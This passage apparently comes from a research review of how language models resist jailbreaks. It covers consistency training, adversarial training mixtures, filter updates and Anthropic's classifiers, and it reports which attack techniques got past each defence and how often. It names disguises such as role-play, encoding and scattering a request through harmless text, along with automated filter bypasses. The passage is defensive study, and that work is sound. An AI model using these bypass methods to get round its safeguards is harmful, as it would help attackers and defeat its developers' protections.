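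The correction also made the models refuse more harmless requests. These refusals rose by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma, so Gemma's apparent success came largely from refusing almost everything.

In Llama, the scenario and the closing instructions of the role-play worked through different components. Attention heads pass information between tokens. Replacing the output of three of them with their output from a prompt without the scenario lowered harmful answers by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the largest reduction, 33.3 points, came from a different kind of component five layers earlier. A patch aimed at the components behind one part of the role-play could therefore miss the other part. A patch where the answer begins could cover both, but only if it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better than this correction did.

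Combining techniques from different families might be even harder to patch. When Li and colleagues had models write out coded requests in plain English before answering, the models went back to refusing many of them, which suggests that the code had made the harm harder to recognise. Role-play seems to leave recognition mostly intact and to weaken refusal instead. An encoded role-play might therefore interfere with both recognition and refusal, and training a model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful would not help when it fails to recognise the harm. To test this, researchers would need to train a model against encoding and role-play separately, then measure recognition and refusal when the two techniques are combined. Chowdhury and colleagues used only readable role-play, and none of these studies compares a model's activations before and after such patches.

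## Training on mixtures of techniques, or on no techniques at all

Developers have three ways to train a model to resist disguised requests. They can train it on a mixture of many jailbreak techniques and hope that the protection carries over to unfamiliar ones. They can use consistency training, which teaches the model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. Or they can train it on plain harmful requests, without any techniques. All three make attacks much less successful, and in one study training on plain requests worked almost as well as training on a mixture. It is less clear how far the protection extends to combinations of techniques, because the tests rarely separated familiar attacks from unfamiliar ones.

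### Techniques from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) builds its mixture from techniques that people already use. Jiang and colleagues searched conversations between chatbots and users who had not been told to attack them, whereas earlier projects had hired attackers or written programs to search for jailbreaks. They found thousands of jailbreak techniques, which they call tactics, and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. Their system combines several tactics at a time into new jailbreaks. According to Ai2, the research institute that released the system, it finds up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems.

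Jiang and colleagues used the system to create WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with responses. Some of the harmful requests are plain and others are disguised. The set also includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, to limit over-refusal. If every disguised request in the training data were harmful, a model could learn to refuse anything disguised without considering what the user wanted.

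Most of the disguises are combinations. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao et al., 2025) searched several collections for ten common tactics, including role-play, softened wording and nested tasks. Its figures add up to an average of about 2.8 of these tactics per request in WildJailbreak, compared with 0.9 to 1.8 in five other collections. These counts are generous, since they include softened wording in 20% to 40% of the requests in the other collections. But WildJailbreak clearly gives a model more practice with combinations, and in the writing-skills experiment such practice carried over to new combinations.

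### One technique or six

Wu and colleagues also built a mixture of their own and tested whether its variety mattered. A language model wrote harmful requests while playing invented characters, and GPT-4o mini wrote a safe response to each. The researchers then disguised each request in six ways:

- encoding
- placing the request inside computer code
- translation into a less common language
- rewriting in the past tense
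- personas
- a bundle of paraphrasing, restructuring and misspelling

They picked one of the six versions at random and used it if it got past Llama 3.1 8B. The mixture therefore consists mainly of single techniques, although the bundle is itself a small combination.

For the main comparison, they trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same requests. One copy saw only past-tense versions, one saw only the bundle, and one saw the mixture. These are the attack success rates, counting only answers that GPT-4o mini gave the highest score for harm:

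| Test | Before training | Past tense | Bundle | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| Requests in Chinese | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV, a mixed collection | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Past-tense requests | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Requests with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |

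The copy trained on the mixture did best or tied for best on every test. Its largest advantage was on requests with personas, but personas were one of the six techniques it was trained on, and the other two copies were not trained on them. Training on the past tense gave no protection against personas.

The first five tests are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, because Wu and colleagues did not disguise them with a technique from the mixture. The average success rate on these tests was 35% before training, 17% after training on the bundle and 12% after training on the mixture. Training on the bundle alone therefore lowered the rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 23 for the mixture. Variety seems to help against unfamiliar attacks, but it helps most against techniques that the mixture includes.

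Part of the mixture's advantage may come from harder examples. The mixture contained disguises that had already worked against Llama 3.1 8B, and Wu and colleagues don't describe filtering the other two training sets this way. This could explain why the copy trained on the mixture also did better on past-tense requests than the copy trained only on those requests.

The comparison also lacks a copy of the model trained on the same requests without any disguise. Another of the team's experiments suggests that such a copy might have done well. Wu and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama, each on 3,000 harmful requests from a different collection, and attacked them with requests from their own mixture. The attacks succeeded 85% of the time before training and 18% after training on the mixture. The rate fell to 21% after training on WildJailbreak and to 29% after training on AttaQ, a collection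 that was not designed around jailbreak techniques. Training on AttaQ therefore lowered the rate by 56 points, compared with 67 for the mixture, even though the test used the mixture's own disguises. The experiment is a weaker test of WildJailbreak, because it used only about 1% of that collection.

Wu and colleagues also used the mixture for attacks. It succeeded on 32% of requests to GPT-4o mini, compared with 13% for the best of the six techniques. They conclude that combining diverse tactics makes attacks stronger. But each request in the mixture was disguised with only one of the six techniques, and the researchers had kept disguises that worked on Llama. The gain therefore probably comes from choosing a suitable technique for each request, which an attacker could also do by trying techniques in turn.

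The study did not test held-out combinations or measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. General helpfulness improved after training, but the starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions well, so training on almost any set of clear responses might have helped.

A fixed mixture also goes out of date as attackers find new techniques. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose having one model continually look for new jailbreak strategies while the defended model adapts to them. This would add techniques to the training data automatically, but only after they are discovered.

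### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from the fact that a model usually refuses a harmful request when it is plain. They use this refusal as the correct response to the disguised version. The method has three steps:

1. Give the model a plain harmful request and save its refusal.
2. Disguise the request, and keep the pair only if the model now answers it.
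3. Train the model to give the saved refusal in response to the disguised request.

If *y* is the saved refusal and *y*ₜ is its token at position *t*, the training minimises:

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens of *y*)

This sum falls as the model assigns the refusal a higher probability. Nobody has to write the refusals by hand. If developers change the model's rules, they can generate a new set of refusals from the updated model.

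A second version of the method trains the model's activations instead of its responses. It minimises the average squared distance between the activations for the disguised request and the original model's activations for the plain one:

average over layers and tokens of |*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)|²

The average covers only the final tokens that both prompts share. Ball and colleagues pushed a model back towards refusal by subtracting a vector while it answered. This version is meant to have a similar effect by permanently changing the model's weights.

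The researchers' disguises included role-play, added text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. After filtering, each model had between 830 and 1,330 training examples. The table gives the results for two Google models. The harmless requests either contain words that sound dangerous or come from the disguised harmless part of WildJailbreak:

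| Model and training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests refused: alarming words | Harmless requests refused: disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Trained on responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Trained on activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
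| Trained on responses | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

Training on responses stopped far more attacks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the disguised harmless requests. The test had only 105 of these, but a 25-point increase is too large to be due to chance. It probably happened because every disguised request in the training data led to a refusal, so Gemini could partly learn to refuse any request that was disguised. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods on their own, and they expect adding some to solve the problem. They also say that some other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

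A model can apparently learn to give the same response to two versions of a prompt while processing them differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to ignore a user's mistaken opinion, training on responses made its activations for the two versions less alike. This difference in processing may limit how far the protection carries over to new disguises, but they did not test that. Their attacks included both seen and unseen jailbreaks, and they did not report results for the two groups separately, so the study has no clean test of held-out techniques or held-out combinations.

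### Learning from the model's own answers

The saved refusals have a drawback. During training, the model only ever continues a refusal that has already begun, so it gets no practice at correcting a harmful answer of its own. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* changes this by using two copies of the same model. The student sees the disguised request and writes an answer. The teacher, which never changes, sees the plain request and scores each token of that answer:

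*δ*ₜ = log *p*(student's token | disguised request) − log *p*(same token | plain request)

Each token's score is the log of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, both given the earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.8, while the teacher, which is about to refuse, gives it only 0.01. The score is log(0.8 / 0.01), or about 4.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the student had instead begun with "Sorry" at a probability of 0.1 and the teacher had given it 0.9, the score would be about −2.2, and training would make the word more likely. The student then writes new answers, so training corrects the mistakes it currently makes.

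Both methods stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, so the researchers also trained an attacker against each copy. The attacker was a small language model that learned from the copy's responses and had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table compares its success rates with scores on a hard science test and a test of following instructions:

| Model and training | Attack success | Science | Instructions |
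| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 40.9% | 84.3% |
| Saved refusals | 16.9% | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Own answers | 0.0% | 43.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 57.1% | 84.1% |
| Saved refusals | 12.0% | 16.7% | 76.9% |
| Own answers | 1.2% | 37.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Saved refusals | 0.0% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| Own answers | 0.0% | 57.6% | 62.1% |

The two zeros for gpt-oss-20b mean different things. After training on saved refusals, the model scored 3.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would get about 25%. It had mostly stopped giving usable answers, so its zero is not evidence of safety. After training on its own answers, the model resisted the attacks and kept most of its abilities.

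The comparison probably makes saved refusals look worse than necessary. The researchers used a learning rate ten times higher for that method and went through the data up to nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues went through theirs once. Training on the model's own answers also hurt performance. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on the science test and about 22 on a maths test, and these losses seem too large to call minimal. The paper says that saved refusals caused much more over-refusal on gpt-oss-20b, but it gives no rates for either method after jailbreak training.

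All the training disguises used role-play or an invented scenario. The attacker could in principle write anything, but it also learned from examples of this kind. The results are strong evidence of protection against persistent role-play attacks, but not of protection against held-out techniques or combinations.

### Training on plain requests alone

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, tested whether a defence needs to see any disguises at all. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the output of a fifth of its attention heads. Each selected head gets a multiplier:

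multiplier = 5^tanh(*s*)

The score *s* depends on the head's own activations at that token. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier on the head's output lies between 1/5 and 5. Training determines which heads are adjusted and how their scores are calculated. The adjustment applies only while the model processes the prompt.

Each version trained on 15 harmful requests with refusals and 15 harmless ones with normal answers. The only difference was whether the harmful requests were plain, were human-written jailbreaks, had a computer-optimised string of text added to them, or were an equal mixture of the three. These are the averages for five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

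| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (no defence) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Optimised strings | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak techniques, raised the rejection rate for human-written jailbreaks from 57% to 94%. For jailbreaks that a second language model had written and refined, the rate rose from 49% to 94%. This suggests that protection does not depend on covering the right techniques. The models could already refuse harmful requests, and strengthening that response was apparently enough to stop most of these attacks.

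Training on plain requests and training on the mixture gave nearly equal results overall, but the results differed more on some attacks. With only 15 harmful examples, the mixture included just five of each type. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on the mixture stopped 73% of the human-written jailbreaks, while training on plain requests stopped 93%. With 60 harmful examples, the mixture's average across all attacks rose to 99.1%, but Obidov and colleagues did not test plain requests with that many examples. Covering several techniques might matter more when there are enough examples of each to learn from.

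The experiment also shows that over-refusal depends on the training method as well as the data. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples as the mixture rejected 96.1% of attacks, almost as many as AttentionSwitch, but they answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests, too few for a useful assistant. Training an image classifier on more kinds of noise can also have a drawback, but a much smaller one.

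### How hard were the attacks?

The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the attacks, so training accounts for only part of the 96.4% rejection rate. Training on plain requests and training on the mixture each stopped about 88% of the attacks that had been getting through. One of the nine types of attack was a plain harmful request, and six others added optimised strings. The undefended models rejected most of these.

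Attackers did better when they could adapt to the defence. The jailbreaks written by a second language model succeeded 51% of the time against the undefended model. Against the version trained on plain requests, the fixed prompts succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 18% when the attacker could refine them using the defended model's responses. Obidov and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks against the version trained on all three types, so training on techniques might still help against a persistent attacker.

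These results seem to conflict with the coding experiment by Li and colleagues, where adding plain-English refusals to the training barely reduced harmful answers in code. One possible reason is that optimised strings and most role-play leave the harmful request readable, whereas a code can hide it. None of the nine attack types was specifically encoding or translation, so the tests left out the disguises against which training on plain requests is most likely to fail.

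The human-written jailbreaks probably included some combinations, since WildJailbreak was one of the four sources of harmful prompts. For the version trained on plain requests, none of the techniques appeared in training. But Obidov and colleagues did not label the techniques in each jailbreak or report results for combinations separately. Their results show that protection can carry over from plain requests to some disguises, but not whether it weakens as an attacker adds more disguises.

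### The missing comparison

TRIDENT, the two consistency studies and AttentionSwitch did not test held-out combinations of techniques that a model had learned separately. The results on plain requests suggest adding a fourth copy of the model to the three-copy patch test and training it on the same harmful requests without any disguise. If that copy resisted the held-out combinations as well as the copy trained on single techniques did, the protection would come from a stronger general tendency to refuse, and patching each technique would have added no protection.

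The combinations should include some that encode the request and some that leave it readable, because training on plain requests may protect against only one kind.

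## Deployed safeguards: fixes, new attacks and screening for harm

Developers of commercial chat models rarely announce which jailbreaks they have patched, so outsiders infer it from which ones stop working. Several studies that have tracked public jailbreaks since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show that known attacks become less effective and new ones replace them, but not that patches pushed attackers to combine techniques. Developers have come to rely more on filters, which they can update within days or train to recognise a dangerous subject in many disguised forms.

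### What happened to well-known jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compares successive versions of one popular family of role-play prompts. Newer versions worked more often than older ones, and the latest worked in all 200 attempts. The paper attributes this to OpenAI noticing and blocking the older versions, which led users to write new ones. But the same pattern would appear without any patches if users had kept improving the prompt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test each version on the model as it was before OpenAI knew about that version.

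*JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested the same attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. In mid-February 2024, around the time of an update to GPT-3.5, all but one of the attacks became less effective on that model. Since the attacks were the same, OpenAI's system must have changed. A drop in nearly every attack at once looks more like the result of a general change than of separate patches, but OpenAI published no notes that would show which it was. The exception was an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, which may have let it adapt to the update. Results on GPT-4 were steadier.

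Public collections give little sign that combinations became more common in 2023. Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered jailbreaks from online communities for *Do Anything Now* (2023), and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that these prompts became shorter over time. This is only weak evidence, because a short prompt can still combine several techniques. The collection also missed some attacks. Jailbreaks reached public websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, and some writers asked others not to share their jailbreaks, to avoid detection.

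Jailbreaks from experts combine techniques more often than published ones. Zhu and colleagues list the techniques used in each of the 28 jailbreaks in their 2026 study. Of the 20 that came from bug-bounty participants and red-teaming organisations, 14 use two or more techniques, compared with 3 of the 8 from published sources. Zhu and colleagues say that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. Their list fits that view, but they chose the jailbreaks for variety, and the difference could be due to chance.

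The clearest sign of an uneven patch comes from Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They compared persona attacks, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character, with disguise attacks, which hide the request in another format or task. An attack succeeded if any of its permitted attempts did. The table shows the best attack of each kind on each model, next to the plain request with the same number of attempts:

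| Attack | Attempts | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Best persona attack | 5 | 100% | 64% | 0% | 1% |
| Plain request | 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Best disguise attack | 36 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |

On the two newer models, adding a persona made a harmful request less likely to succeed than sending it plainly. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against well-known personas. The disguise attacks had more attempts, but that explains little of their success on these models, because 31 extra attempts raised the plain request's success rate by only one point. Luo and Han dropped persona attacks from the rest of their study because the attacks were so weak alone, so their study doesn't show whether adding a persona to a disguise would make it more effective or easier to detect.

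### A jailbreak that still worked on the next model

Attackers sometimes don't need a new jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every plain harmful request, but a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the requests. Using it took about 15 minutes and no special skill. Two attacks that the researchers developed themselves, in 45 and 150 minutes, each worked on 99.6%.

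The result shows that a model can refuse every plain request and still have almost no protection against a familiar technique. Struppek and colleagues conclude that the known flaw remained unpatched. If so, there was no patch to test, and the result isn't evidence about whether patches protect against combinations. DeepSeek's earlier R1 model had similar problems. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and all 50 worked.

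Anyone can download an open model and keep the copy. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service or train a more resistant successor, but it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

### Updating a filter from one example

A company that runs its own model can respond to a new jailbreak by updating a filter. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this works when the developer has seen only one successful example of each of six attacks. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful goals. The researchers used these imitations and harmless requests to retrain a filter that reads the user's request. They then adjusted its strictness so that it would block about as many harmless requests as before.

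The updated filter lowered the success rate of the same six attacks by an average of 99.6% across three protected models. It lowered the success rate of variants it had not seen by 93.6%, so the protection carried over well but not completely.

Three of the six variants add a second technique to the attack that the filter had learned:

| Attack in the training data | Unseen variant | Second technique added? |
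| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting by a second language model | Also translates and misspells words | Yes |
| An instruction that conflicts with refusing | Also prescribes an opening for the answer | Yes |
| Gradual build-up over several messages | Also encodes the messages | Yes |
| Request inside an unfinished document | Different kind of document | No |
| Many planted examples | More examples | No |
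| Encoding | Different encoding | No |

The first variant is especially relevant because translated and misspelled words also featured in the unfinished-document attack. If the filter was trained on all six attacks together, as appears to be the case, its training data included both techniques separately but not this combination. In that case, the test is close to testing a copy of a model trained only on single techniques, except that it tests a filter instead of the model. However, the 93.6% is an average over all six variants, so the result for the combinations could be weaker. Peng and colleagues also did not train a second filter on the combinations for comparison.

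Protection also depends on how the developer builds the patch. The researchers also tested text-matching rules that a language model wrote to catch the observed attacks. These rules did nearly as well as the retrained filter on familiar attacks but noticeably worse on the variants, presumably because they matched particular wordings. The retrained filter improved substantially when the researchers generated more imitations of each attack, and when a more capable model wrote them.

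A practical weakness of this approach is that the developer must first notice a successful attack, which attackers can use freely until then. Companies still consider the method useful, and *Rapid Poison*, a paper about its security, reports that Anthropic's safeguards include it.

An update can also weaken protection against other attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half of them harmful. They replaced 200 of the harmful ones with examples resembling one family of attack, then reset the detector's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of harmless prompts. These are the shares of attacks that it detected on four small models:

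| Model | Target family: before, after | Eleven other families: before, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 4.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 100% | 56.3%, 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the update fixed a serious weakness but lowered detection elsewhere by about six or seven points. On Mistral, it made everything worse. As a control, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced the same number of prompts with ordinary harmful ones. Detection of the other families then fell just as much on Llama 2, so the new examples don't explain that loss. It fell far less on Mistral. Some of these losses might disappear if a developer added examples without removing others. Even so, a developer who tests an update only on the attack it was meant to stop could miss a new weakness.

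### Screening for dangerous subjects

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that screen for dangerous subjects, such as making chemical weapons, whatever technique the attacker uses. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They turned to filters partly because training the model itself on successful attacks had not reliably generalized in early experiments, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

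The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, while helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic makes the training data from this list in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category, both harmful and harmless.
2. Programs and language models alter these texts by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, both singly and in combination.
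3. Another model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks.

One filter checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer immediately.

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. The company offered outside red-teamers up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. Their techniques included role-play, encoding, split requests and gradual build-up. They submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

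The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would work. An improved version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automatically generated combinations of techniques, it stopped more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without filters.

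This test is some of the strongest evidence that protection can extend to unfamiliar combinations, because it included 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from the altered training data. However, the researchers chose the filters' strictness partly by how many of the test attacks the filters caught, which may have slightly inflated the result. It is also unclear whether training on combinations was necessary, because the training data contained both combinations and single techniques. Filters trained on more alterations generally caught more attacks.

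In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. Anthropic (2025) reports that 339 participants answered at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons, and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included the familiar techniques of encoding, role-play, replacing sensitive words and planting instructions.

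Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them after the first successful attacks. The participants also had an automatic grader that showed them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in having separate filters for requests and answers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the request filter missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. An attack that did both could get past both filters, even though each worked well on undisguised text.

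*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's solution, a single filter that reads the answer alongside the request. This filter was more expensive, so later versions first screen everything cheaply and send only suspicious exchanges to the larger filter. In the final version, the cheap screen is a probe on the protected model's own activations, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the four designs. A serious bypass is an attack that answered at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

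| Design | Relative cost | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that security improved. If the final design were as easy to break as the first, red-teamers would still find this few bypasses about one time in seven. The questions, the rewards and the protected models also changed between rounds. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no one found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the final design. No one found one for the third design during the official programme either, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it,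 using automated tools and considerable effort.

Automated tools have since beaten the deployed filters too. Zhu and colleagues tried their 28 jailbreaks on three protected Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests. One of the attacks, which Davies and colleagues published in 2026, automatically searches for text that misleads the filter. It got past the filter on 92% to 100% of the requests. Most of the other attacks almost never worked, although a few elaborate ones succeeded more than half the time.

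The most effective attack on the filter therefore did not combine familiar disguises. The many combinations that failed are encouraging, but about half of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, so the company may have trained its filters on some of them. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but that test left out attacks that adapt to the system's responses.

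### Do layered disguises spoil the answers?

Getting past a filter is of little use to an attacker if the disguise keeps the model from giving a good answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports this problem for two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that each scattered the request and disguised the answer. The model's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other.

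The loss shrinks in more capable models. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking disguised harmless questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The table gives averages over the 28 jailbreaks for two of their five tests:

| Model | Science: plain, disguised | Planning lab work: plain, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6%, 39.1% | 57.6%, 39.7% |
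| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2%, 56.6% | 66.7%, 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3%, 68.5% | 75.8%, 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, longest reasoning | 92.4%, 87.3% | 97.0%, 73.2% |

Even when the questions were disguised, Opus 4.6 did better on both tests than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions. An attacker may therefore get more help from a strong model through a clumsy jailbreak than from an older model with no safeguards. The drop in performance on laboratory planning was still large, and the models generally lost more on tests that required more reasoning.

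Longer disguises lowered answer quality more (Spearman correlation 0.69), whether or not they used ciphers. But length measures layering imperfectly, because one wordy encoding can add more text than several short techniques combined. A direct test would compare each combination with its component techniques on the same questions. The automated attack that got past Anthropic's filters was the most effective against them, but it lowered Opus 4.6's scores by only about 2%, among the smallest drops of any attack.

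Disguises may reduce a model's performance more in long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training carried out biology research over many steps, using tools and delegating parts of the work. Nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for single questions. The model often slipped back into plain language, which a monitor could have caught, so a more careful attacker might lose more or less performance than this. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lower-quality answers as a safeguard.

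### Combining defences

Defences, like models, can fail against combinations of techniques that they resist individually. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence in which the model checks requests itself. Two attack ingredients had success rates of at most 4.7% and 3.0% when used separately, but together they succeeded on 15% to 67% of harmful requests, depending on the model.

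An attacker who defeats one defence may still fail against a second. Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and combined, that filter requests, change them before the model reads them, or filter answers. They discarded the defences and combinations that most reduced the quality of ordinary answers, then tried the rest against five strong attacks. No single defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations stopped many more attacks with little loss of quality. Most tests used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are easy to attack, though the chosen defences also worked on the newer GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

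To rank defences, they averaged the relative reduction in success over the attacks:

average over attacks of (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before

A defence that completely stopped four of the five attacks and had no effect on the fifth would score 80%, but an attacker could just use the fifth. Luo and Han also ran the attacks one at a time and didn't merge them into new combinations meant to get past several stages at once.

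Adding a defence helps most when it catches attacks that the others miss. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and a second misses 20%, together they miss 2% if their errors are independent, but 10% if the second catches nothing new. Anthropic's researchers measured this overlap on exchanges from red-teamers. Their probe and a separate filter agreed less about which exchanges were suspicious than two separate filters did, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the filter with the lower error stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two separate filters, and used less computation.
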